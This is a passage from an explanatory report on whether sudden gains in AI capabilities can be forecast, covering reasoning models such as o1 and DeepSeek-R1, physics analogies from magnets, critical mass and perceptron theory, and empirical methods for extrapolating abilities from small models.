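In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on the AIME, a competition for strong American school mathematicians, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model, solved 12 per cent.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good results. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for a similar model in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. To make this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, they started with a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and had it answer each question several times. A program checked the final answers, and training made the tokens of the better answers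 more probable. This training included no demonstrations of how to reason. The model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its answers grew steadily longer.

Several people had expected something like OpenAI's o1. In 2020 Gwern asked whether researchers would soon use a huge pretrained model as the backbone of a reinforcement-learning agent that also planned ahead and trained on thousands of tasks such as coding. In October 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes", though he was judging his own forecast, which he had phrased as a question. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues trained a language model on its own written explanations, using only those that led to correct answers. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test for AI systems, described o1 as applying the known technique of asking a model to think step by step, both in training and in use. The venture-capital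 firm Sequoia Capital wrote that combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning used in the Go program AlphaGo was a "holy grail" for many laboratories, but it wrote this after o1 came out and had an interest in making the result sound important.

The idea was widely discussed, but its timing and performance were not predicted. None of these sources gave a date or a score.

### Did the "aha moment" hold up?

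Guo and colleagues also reported an unexpected change during training, when R1-Zero suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often while reconsidering its work. In one solution, it stopped partway through and wrote that it had reached an "aha moment". They took this as a sign that the model had developed new ways of reasoning by itself.

Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3 Base, the model from which R1-Zero started. It already wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did this more often, but its self-corrections did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. Researchers at Essential AI, in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), found that models still in pretraining could already correct faulty reasoning if someone added "Wait," to the end of it.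 *From Emergence to Control* (2025) compared a small pretrained model with a version trained on R1's output and found spontaneous self-reflection in both, though much less in the original.

Liu and colleagues also found that some of the growth in answer length could come from a quirk in DeepSeek's training formula, which divides each answer's reward or penalty by the answer's length. If the model gets one of four attempts right, each wrong answer has a penalty of about 0.58. That works out to 0.0029 per token for a wrong answer of 200 tokens, but only 0.00029 per token for one of 2,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so wrong answers tend to get longer. The team removed the division and trained a model that performed as well with fewer wasted tokens.

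There is some evidence on the other side. *SRPO* (2025) reports little checking or reflection early in its reinforcement learning and gradually more later. This surprised the researchers, who measured it by counting answers that contained certain phrases.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of those phrases, undercuts this kind of counting. It examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from models that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs use of the word stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. One model improved from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent and used "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models adopted the word when developers fine-tuned them on reasoning written by other models.

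Kou and colleagues could also follow OLMo-3 through training, because its developers released copies from each stage. The model wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main pretraining and 4.03 times after a later stage whose data included reasoning examples. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to about 12.7. So reinforcement learning can amplify the habit but seldom creates it. Kou and colleagues identified the stage at which the model picked up the word, but not the examples that taught it.

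The large gains in accuracy also call for some caution. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular starting model, solved 69 per cent of the same 500 problems when given only the question, and none when the question was wrapped in DeepSeek's prompt format. In Kou and colleagues' own run from this model, accuracy rose from 16.9 to 76 per cent. Much of that rise may have come from recovering an ability the prompt had hidden.

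Guo and colleagues' main result still stands, since a model that solves 78 per cent of AIME problems is far more useful than one that solves 16 per cent. But the "aha moment" is poor evidence that reinforcement learning produced self-correction from nothing. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already had substantial potential for complex reasoning.

### What reasoning models imply about scale

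R1-Zero has the same number of parameters as the model it started from, but the training signal and the length of the answers changed. Someone who had extended the scaling law for pretraining loss to 2024 would have missed the improvement, even if they had forecast the loss perfectly. This counts against the strong scaling hypothesis if that hypothesis means that larger pretraining runs are enough.

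o1 supports Sutton's broader claim, because its method also improves with computation. OpenAI reports that o1's accuracy on the AIME rises smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. It also reports that the limits on scaling this method differ substantially from those on pretraining. OpenAI could extrapolate from these results once it had o1, but earlier forecasters would have had to guess that a new trend was about to start.

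### Foreseen in direction, unpredicted in timing

Some researchers foresaw the broad move to general models, but most of their colleagues ignored or doubted them. Weaver proposed a statistical approach to language in 1949, Halevy's group recommended learning from unlabelled text in 2009, and Collobert's group asked in 2011 whether predicting text could teach a network about the world. Nobody seems to have forecast that one text predictor would replace most specialised language systems by about 2020. Even Collobert's group doubted the approach that eventually worked.

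Some parts of the shift were predictable with the tools of the time. Falling storage prices and the crossing curves in translation were useful warnings, and Hestness's method could forecast the error of a single-task system. No comparable method could have forecast generality, but laboratories could have discovered it earlier by running inexpensive experiments like GPT-1, so the shift was very likely predictable in principle. Reasoning models had a similar history. Many people expected progress in that direction, but nobody published a forecast of how large the advance would be or when it would come. Because these models came from a new way of training, they are evidence that AI will keep surprising forecasters who follow a single trend, but weaker evidence that larger models will do so through scale alone.

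## Do phase transitions in physics support the expectation of surprises?

Steinhardt's argument starts from physics, where adding more of the same thing can produce something new. If learning systems behave like matter in this respect, we would have a reason to expect surprises that doesn't depend on a few cases from the history of deep learning. But physicists can often calculate in advance where a sharp change will occur, so the comparison could also count against the claim that such changes are unpredictable.

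### What Anderson argued

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepts that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, including living bodies. He rejects the "constructionist hypothesis" that someone who knew those laws could work out from them how large systems behave. Chemistry obeys the laws of particle physics, but he argues that chemists need their own laws and concepts, and that finding these is as fundamental as particle physics research.

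His main example is broken symmetry, in which a large system is less symmetrical than the laws that govern it. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom on one side of a triangle of hydrogen atoms. The laws are the same for both sides, and the nitrogen slips back and forth through the triangle about 30 billion times a second, so on average it spends equal time on each side. Phosphine, a similar molecule twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never flip. The sugars that living things make all twist the same way, although the laws equally allow the mirror image.

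Crystals and magnets also break symmetries, and so do superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance. Anderson notes that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they did so.

Anderson argues that deducing the behavior of large systems from basic laws is all but impossible in practice, which is a claim about weak emergence. He does not claim that large systems are unpredictable. A forecaster who measures small systems and extends the trend does not need this deduction. In Anderson's examples, heavier molecules turn inside out more slowly, so a chemist who had measured the light ones could have guessed that sugar would hardly ever do it. He does write that a crystal "suddenly and unpredictably" shows a new symmetry, but he adds that people could work out the regularity of crystals from observation in the mid-19th century.

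Anderson was also cautious about applying the idea beyond physics. He expected new kinds of behaviour at each level of complexity, but wrote that there "may well be no useful parallel" between the simplest cases in physics and chemistry and truly complex biological and cultural ones. A network trained on human writing seems closer to the complex cases.

### What physicists mean by a phase transition

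Physicists describe a phase transition with two quantities. The control parameter is what the experimenter varies, such as temperature. The order parameter measures the state of the whole system, such as how strongly a piece of iron is magnetised. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. In a second-order transition, it grows continuously from zero, but the curve has a sharp corner at the critical point.

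The Ising model of a magnet is the standard example. Each atom is a tiny magnet that points up or down and tends to line up with the others. Let m be the average direction, from −1 (all down) to 1 (all up). In the simplest version, the mean-field model, every atom responds to the average of all the others, and with no outside magnet nearby m must satisfy:

m = tanh((Tc / T) × m)

Here T is the temperature, Tc is the critical temperature, and tanh is a function that rises steeply near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Above Tc the only solution is m = 0. Below it, two others appear, one positive and one negative:

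| Temperature as a share of Tc | Size of m |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |

Cooling the magnet to 1 per cent below Tc raises m by 0.17, and cooling it further to 10 per cent below adds only another 0.35. The theory predicts that a symmetry will break and how large m will be, but not the sign of m, because tiny disturbances determine which way the magnet points.

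The sharp corner exists only in an infinitely large magnet. At Tc, the typical size of m in this model is about 0.3 for 100 atoms, 0.09 for 10,000 and 0.009 for 100 million, and it reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely many atoms. A lump of iron has so many atoms that nobody could tell the difference. Large networks have billions of parameters, but it isn't obvious that parameters play the same role as atoms.

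An experimenter who cooled a magnet towards its critical temperature, Tc, and recorded only its magnetisation would measure zero all the way down to Tc. She could also apply a weak magnetic field and measure how strongly the iron responds. In the mean-field model, 1 divided by this response is proportional to T − Tc. If this inverse is 1.0 at 2Tc and 0.5 at 1.5Tc, a straight line through the two points reaches zero at Tc. The response serves as a progress measure, and physicists know to look for it in any magnet of this kind, but a first-order transition may give no such warning.

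The mean-field model can also get the critical temperature badly wrong. For atoms on a flat square grid, it predicts 4 units, while the exact value, which Lars Onsager published in 1944, is about 2.27. For atoms in a single line, it predicts a transition at 2 units, but there is none at any temperature above zero.

### Critical mass, calculated before any bomb

The chain reaction in uranium, Steinhardt's own example, is a sharp change that physicists calculated before anyone had produced it. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the fragments release more neutrons. Each of these either splits another nucleus or is lost, mostly through the surface. Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A larger sphere loses a smaller share of its neutrons, so k rises smoothly with size and reaches 1 at the critical mass. If k is 0.99, a chain reaction shrinks to about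 0.004 per cent of its starting strength after 1,000 generations. If k is 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold over the same 1,000 generations, which take a few millionths of a second in pure uranium-235.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls (1940), in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, estimated it for the British government:

1. They took 2.3 neutrons per fission and assumed that neutrons don't bounce off nuclei without splitting them. The critical radius is then 0.8 times the mean free path, the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus.
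2. They assumed that each nucleus presents a target of 10^-23 square centimetres. In metal with a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, this gives a mean free path of 2.6 centimetres.
3. The critical radius is therefore 2.1 centimetres, and a sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.

*The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) gives the modern figure as about 46 kilograms, so the estimate was too low by a factor of 77. Reed blames the assumed target size, as does Pearson (2024) in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*. According to *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026), the assumed size was 20 times larger than the value physicists knew in 1940, and Frisch and Peierls also ignored scattering, which physicists knew to be large. The critical radius is inversely proportional to the target size and the mass is proportional to the cube of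 the radius, so halving the target size makes the critical mass eight times larger.

Frisch and Peierls were right that a threshold existed and that crossing it would release enormous energy. They also predicted many of the consequences, including radiation that would kill people long after the explosion. Only their estimate of the critical mass was badly wrong. The forecast was still useful, and Reed credits the memorandum with starting the British wartime programme. It was also more than a lucky guess by two people, since *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) counts at least seven attempts at such calculations in those years, and Peierls had published a formula for a critical mass in 1939 without putting numbers into it.

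But they could do this only because the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered fission at the end of 1938, and physicists had since measured how many neutrons it releases. They therefore knew which quantities determined k. The uranium case shows that people can predict the kind of sharp change that will happen and still get the amount wrong, but it does not give AI forecasters a method, because nobody has an equivalent of k for most abilities of a language model.

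Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared AI with nuclear physics. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, a page by AI Impacts, points out that he means the moment when a pile of uranium goes from inert to extremely reactive, not the leap in explosive power, which by 1945 had reached 4,500 times that of earlier explosives. Only the change in the pile resembles a phase transition, and it is also the one that physicists could calculate.

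### A network with a computable jump

The best evidence that the physics applies to learning comes from a network simple enough to solve mathematically. A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is positive. Suppose a "teacher" perceptron has 1,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and a "student" has to find them from random examples labeled with the teacher's outputs.

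Around 1990, Géza Györgyi and, separately, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990), applied methods that physicists had developed for disordered magnets. They predicted that the student's error on new examples would drop abruptly to zero at a certain number of examples. For the best possible student, this happens at about 1.249 examples per weight. At that point, the overlap between the student's weights and the teacher's, which is the order parameter in the review *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, jumps to 1.

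The jump comes from the number of possible students of each quality. Each example rules out every student that disagrees with the teacher on it:

- A student with 10 wrong weights out of 1,000 gives the wrong answer to about 6 per cent of questions. There are about 3 × 10^23 such students, but each has only a 2 in 10^29 chance of agreeing with the teacher on 1,000 examples. Almost certainly none survives.
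- A student with 150 wrong weights gets about 25 per cent of questions wrong. Its chance of surviving 1,000 examples is far smaller still, but there are so many such students that about 10^55 survive on average.

The first 1,000 examples eliminate the nearly perfect students but leave a vast number of mediocre ones. Further examples eliminate those too, leaving only the teacher's own weights. The student's error can't approach zero gradually because no nearly perfect students remain.

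This count gives a threshold of 1.448 examples per weight, which Lyuu and Rivin derive in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*. That is somewhat too high, because rare, unhelpful sets of examples leave huge numbers of wrong students and inflate the average. An earlier proof, by Baum and Lyuu (1991) in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, guaranteed perfect generalisation only from 2.082 examples per weight. The physicists' figure is lower, but mathematicians did not consider the method behind it rigorous until Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved it correct in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*.

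So a learning system can change abruptly, and theorists predicted this change decades before grokking made sudden generalisation famous. But small changes to the set-up remove the jump. If the weights can take any value instead of only +1 or −1, the error falls smoothly because there are always students slightly better than the current one. It falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples, as *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) also derives. The weights in ordinary neural networks are much closer to this smooth case.

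A practical learner also needs more examples than the theoretical threshold. Barbier and colleagues studied an efficient algorithm that reaches perfect generalisation only from about 1.493 examples per weight. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the examples contain enough information to identify the teacher, but the researchers know of no efficient method for doing so and tend to think none exists.

The most striking case is a perceptron that answers yes only when the absolute value of its weighted sum exceeds a cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the best possible learner does no better than guessing until it has one example per weight, and then it is perfect. The efficient algorithm needs about 1.566 examples per weight. An ordinary neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, and it used many more examples and training steps. A forecast based only on the theory would have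 been right about the jump for an ideal learner but wrong for the network people would actually have trained.

### Deep linear networks learn in steps

In the perceptron the change comes with more data, but Andrew Saxe and colleagues found a stepwise pattern over training time in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Such a network can represent no more than a single layer can, but it learns differently because each layer's weights multiply the next layer's.

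Saxe and colleagues showed that it learns each pattern in the data separately. If the data describe living things, the difference between plants and animals is a strong pattern, and the difference between two kinds of bird is a weak one. With one hidden layer and small starting weights, the part of a pattern that the network has learned by time t is:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s / a0 − 1) × e^(−2st))

Here s is the strength of the pattern in the data, a0 is the small value that a starts from, and the learning rate sets the unit of time. With a0 = 0.001, the network learns patterns of three different strengths at these times:

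| Strength s | 10% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 4.55 |

The network finishes learning the strongest pattern when it has learned almost nothing of the others, so its error falls in steps with pauses between them. Each step is a smooth S-shaped curve, not a singularity, and is predictable because a researcher can calculate every s from the training data before training starts. An observer who saw only the error could not tell during a pause that another step was coming.

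Real networks are not linear, so the formula does not apply to them directly, but it could explain plateaus and sudden gains without assuming a threshold in network size.

### Do language models have real phase transitions?

A claim that a language model undergoes a phase transition in the physicists' sense requires an order parameter and evidence that the change gets sharper as the system grows. Several recent papers use the term but meet these requirements to very different degrees.

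In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict the next character in a small collection of Shakespeare. They tracked how long the words it produced were, how many were real and how varied they were. These measures shifted together early in training, when the output changed from fragments to words, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. They propose word coherence as an order parameter.

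The finding is a good example of a change that doesn't show in the loss. But it is weak evidence of a phase transition, because Hong and Hong describe only one size of network, and in a single finite system a phase transition can't be distinguished from a steep but smooth change. They cite a review in which Bahri and colleagues caution that deep learning operates far from thermal equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor there. They also cite stronger theoretical work by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, who analysed grokking in a two-layer network as a first-order transition between a memorising state and a generalising one.

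Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) come much closer to the physicists' standard in *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, but they simulated a random grammar rather than studying a trained model. The grammar is a set of rules that grows a sentence by replacing symbols with other symbols. One rule can change a symbol according to its two neighbours, and a "temperature" controls how strongly the neighbours matter.

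The researchers measured magnetisation, which is high when one symbol dominates the sentence, in sentences of 16 to 4,096 symbols. In their main example, signs of a transition appeared at a temperature of about 0.24 and grew stronger as the sentences got longer. Below that temperature, distant symbols remained related. They identified the transition as a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, in which such relationships persist throughout the colder phase, not only at the critical point.

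The result is surprising because a line of atoms that affect only their neighbours normally has no phase transition. Toji and colleagues suggest that distant symbols may still be related because they were close together when the sentence was short. They conclude that the transition comes from the nature of language. That goes beyond their evidence, since they borrowed the neighbour rule from a standard model of magnets and their grammar has no meaning or facts. An earlier claim by Eric DeGiuli, who introduced random language models, also led to a dispute. Even if they are right, their system grows by lengthening a sentence, not by adding parameters to a network, so the result gives no reason to expect a new ability in a larger model.

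Samuel Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought* (unrelated to the 1972 essay), compares models of different sizes. He recorded the internal activity of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, as they reasoned through problems. In legal problems, the number of dimensions needed to describe most of this activity fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. In mathematics it stayed at 501. He calls the fall in legal problems crystallisation and describes it as a phase transition, but comparing two sizes can't show whether the change was sharp. The models also come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so size may not be the only cause.

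Krakauer and colleagues accept a phase transition as one route to emergence, but they don't think double descent qualifies, because ordinary regression shows it too. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In networks trained on a task, test error peaked as the statistical pattern of the learned weights changed from one mathematical form to another. Similar evidence from language models of many sizes would make the comparison with physics much stronger.

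### How much of the analogy is evidence

The strongest evidence here comes from solvable networks. They prove that a learning system can improve abruptly without any abrupt change in its design, and that ordinary error scores may give no warning. They also show that the right theory makes it possible to calculate where the jump will occur. This supports Steinhardt's expectation of sharp changes but undercuts the idea that sharpness makes them unpredictable.

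Anderson's essay and the example of uranium are only suggestive about language models. Physics has many transitions, but it also has long ranges without abrupt changes, such as when water is heated from 20 to 80 °C. Without knowing which case a new model resembles, nobody can use the analogy to estimate the probability that it will surprise us.

Whether such a surprise could be foreseen depends on which physical example fits. Frisch and Peierls knew the mechanism but lacked a good measurement, so better data would have corrected their forecast. Physicists observed superconductivity in 1911 but could not explain it until 1957. For most abilities of language models, researchers are closer to the physicists of 1911, because they can observe what a model does but have no theory that derives it from the parts. Their one advantage is that they can train smaller versions of the same system and measure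 them.

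## How well can sudden gains be forecast from the models themselves?

Even without a theory of a model's abilities, researchers can try to forecast them from measurements. Since 2023, several groups have tried this, some by extrapolating results from small models to larger ones and others by looking inside a network during a single training run for signs of what it is about to learn.

### Forecasting GPT-4 from a thousandth of its compute

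Bowman's main example of predictability was a forecast that OpenAI made before GPT-4 had finished training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the team fitted a scaling law shortly after the run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the law predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. They also forecast its results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python.

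For this they used the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, which can register an ability too slight to show up in a single attempt. Averaged over a group of problems, the pass rates followed this law:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Suppose that −ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k), where C is the training compute and α and k are positive constants. Suppose also that a model with a ten-thousandth of the final compute solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, and one with a thousandth solves it in 5 per cent. Then −ln(pass rate) falls from 4.6 to 3.0, about 35 per cent. If this relationship holds, each further tenfold increase in compute lowers it by the same proportion, so it reaches 0.82 at full compute, a pass rate of 44 per cent.

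OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-4 before training ended, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one whose results it plotted, and nearly as good for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

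This is strong evidence that people can forecast an ability that small models already have to a slight degree. But the method works only if every small model solves each problem at least once. A sudden gain would have been most surprising on the 15 hardest problems, and OpenAI made no forecast for those.

### Finding thresholds with public models

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models just to make a forecast. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 existing models from 21 families instead:

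1. They collected each model's scores on eight standard tests, including general knowledge, school mathematics and programming.
2. They compressed the eight scores into three numbers with principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising measurements that rise and fall together. The three numbers kept about 97 per cent of the variation between models, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent.
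3. For each task they wanted to forecast, they fitted an S-shaped curve linking these numbers to the scores of the weaker models.
4. They used the curve to forecast the scores of the stronger models.

The weaker group was 47 models trained with no more compute than Meta's Llama 2 7B. Wei and colleagues had called four of the tasks emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Ruan and colleagues could often locate the point where scores start to rise sharply, using only models that did slightly better than guessing. Forecasts from training compute alone were much worse, because some model families gain more ability than others from the same compute.

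The team published its fitted curves in May 2024. The curves still held when the team checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model in the weaker group. A similar method used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to forecast GPT-4's scores on tests of multi-step tasks.

The arithmetic tasks needed a lower limit on training compute for the weaker group, because too many of its models were already nearly perfect at them. That limit was 8.4 × 10^22 operations, about a quarter of the 3.2 × 10^23 or so that GPT-3 took to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Yet GPT-3 got only 29 per cent of two-digit multiplications right. A compute threshold for one family of models can therefore be badly wrong for another.

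Ruan and colleagues worked out the stronger models' scores on the other tasks from those models' actual scores on the eight standard tests, so the results are not strictly forecasts of future models. Before a model exists, a forecaster must estimate the standard scores too, which adds another source of error. Estimating them may be feasible within one family of models, since the three summary numbers rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of compute.

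### Fine-tuning a small model to anticipate a larger one

If every existing model is only guessing, neither method has much of a trend to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got a signal from such models by fine-tuning small ones on the task. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at a smaller scale than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on more examples lowered that scale further.

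They describe a model's score as flat until its pretraining loss L falls to a threshold E, and rising in a straight line after that:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

B is the score from guessing and A is the steepness of the rise. The threshold depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E = k × (ln D)^α + c

The researchers fitted k, α and c to models fine-tuned on different amounts of data, D. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

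They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of public models. They fitted the formulas to saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model from different points in its training, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These are the largest gaps in compute across which the forecasts succeeded:

| Task | Compute needed for success, relative to the models used for the forecast |
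|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues acknowledge that this is far smaller than the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's forecast. It is also smaller than the thirteenfold gap between the two largest GPT-3 models, where accuracy on three-digit addition rose sharply.

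The researchers counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss threshold, which can be a generous margin. In another experiment, they forecast when a larger Llama 2 model would start to solve APPS, a difficult set of programming problems on which the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.16 per cent. They predicted that this would happen at a loss about 0.15 lower, which corresponds to roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. By that conversion, an error of 0.1 in the loss would put the size wrong by a factor of nearly three. Loss falls faster with size in smaller models, so the same error there would mean a smaller error in size. Meta released no Llama 2 model of the predicted size, so nobody has checked the forecast.

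The larger models had already begun to succeed at all four tasks in the main test, so the results don't show how often the method would forecast an ability that never develops. The researchers also don't know whether fine-tuning brings out something the small model already has or speeds up a change that would have happened later. They expect the method to work less well for tasks that combine many skills.

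Their results also bear on the mirage argument, which holds that sudden gains come from the choice of score. They still found a threshold on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they scored models by the probability each one gave to the right answer.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

A year after Schaeffer's mirage paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined how a smooth trend changes when it is converted into a multiple-choice score. The study used five families of models and twelve well-known tests.

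The mark depends on which answer gets the highest probability, and an invented question shows why that is hard to forecast:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong answer | 0.5% | 3% | 3.5% |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the right answer doubles each time, so it is easy to extend. The mark goes up and down because larger models also get better at recognising plausible wrong answers, so forecasting it requires forecasting both rows.

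Researchers measured how closely models' results on individual school science questions tracked their training compute. For about 90 per cent of questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75. When they divided that probability by the total for all the options, only 40 per cent of questions did. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

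The Brier score did no better than the divided probabilities, although in the mirage paper switching to it had made LaMDA's jumps disappear.

These correlations are for individual questions, and much of the noise should cancel out in a test with thousands of questions. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Gadre and others in which averages over dozens of tests gave clearer trends than single tasks did. It is therefore hardest to forecast one narrow skill from a short test.

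### Trends that change direction

A forecaster can also get the direction wrong. Hindsight Neglect, a task in OpenAI's report, describes a gambler with a 94 per cent chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6 per cent chance of winning 5. He plays and wins. The model has to say whether he made the right decision. He did not, because the bet loses about 47 dollars on average. The prompt first gives ten worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so a model can get them all right by looking only at the outcome.

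OpenAI's smaller models did worse on this task as they grew, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to fail, but it did well.

The task came from a contest that asked the public for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that it drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers gave no second prizes and did not award the $100,000 grand prize, partly because many entries hadn't shown that the failures would matter in the real world. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. They suggest four causes:

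- **Strong memory of familiar text.** When a prompt asks for an exact copy of a sentence with a typing error in it, larger models are more likely to correct the error.
- **Imitation of bad patterns in the training text.** Larger models were worse at a simple logical step: if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false.
- **An easier task that resembles the real one.** Asked what a beagle is *not* a type of, larger models tend to choose "dog".
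- **Misleading examples in the prompt.** Hindsight Neglect belongs here.

The beagle question suggests how a trend can reverse. Small models can't handle the question format and answer at random. Larger ones associate beagles with dogs but don't account for the "not", so they score worse than chance. A still larger model might account for the "not" and do well. The scores of Google's PaLM models fell and then recovered with scale on several of the winning tasks, including Hindsight Neglect. On another task, the prompt told models to ignore an instruction hidden in later text. Performance there improved with scale at first and then got worse.

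The organisers searched for such cases, so the contest does not show how common they are. But it does show that a consistent trend over several model sizes can fail to predict performance at the next size. A forecaster could allow for a reversal by checking whether the real task contains an easier one, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

### An early warning within one training run

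Forecasts across model sizes don't show when an ability will appear in a particular training run. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted for induction heads gives the same prediction for every run with the same batch and context size. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict the differences between such runs.

Copying requires two attention heads, and Howe used the earlier one, the previous-token head, as a warning sign. He trained 30 two-layer transformers, which differed only in random seed, on an artificial language. He also trained 15 networks that could not learn to copy repeated sequences, either because their text contained no repeats or because they had only one layer.

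The 30 networks learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off a median of 975 steps before a network learned to copy, and the order of the alarms almost matched the order in which the networks learned (rank correlation 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs just as well but gave a median of only 50 steps' warning, so it was detecting a change already under way. None of the 15 blocked networks set off the alarm.

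Howe used half of the successful runs to set an interval 300 steps wide, and it covered the arrival time in all 15 of the others. He fixed the rule before running two blind tests. With wider networks and less repetitive text, all 10 intervals were correct. With a different artificial language, 9 out of 10 were correct, as expected of a 90 per cent interval.

Howe next built a language to break the rule. In it, the previous token helps to predict the next one, so a network benefits from forming the previous-token head even if it can never learn to copy. The alarm went off in all 10 of the blocked runs. His fix, which he had also written down before the test, was to sound the alarm only if the network showed a small improvement at copying at the same check. This gave no false alarms in either language. Ten new runs that did learn to copy did so in exactly the order in which their alarms had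 sounded, with a median warning of 1,900 steps.

The 975-step gap depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. But across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84 per cent of the way to the arrival of the ability. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. An alarm at step 5,000 would mean arrival between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The ability arrived within this range in all five runs of a third blind test, which used a learning rate he had not tried before. However, the range is fairly wide. Its upper end is 23 per cent above its lower end, while in the original 30 runs the slowest network took only 31 per cent longer than the fastest, so the range is most useful when the settings change.

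Howe, the preprint's only author, ran the experiments on one graphics card with very small networks. He recorded his predictions in his own public code repository, not with an independent registry. In seven sets of public models with up to a billion parameters, he found that the previous-token head also formed before copying did. But those models have only one run per configuration, so he couldn't use them to test forecasts for individual seeds.

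The same paper covers 466 grokking runs. An alarm based on the size of the parameters, the quantity in the formulas for the grokking delay, worked in ordinary runs. It gave no warning when the researchers changed training so that the parameters could not shrink as usual.

### Other hidden signs

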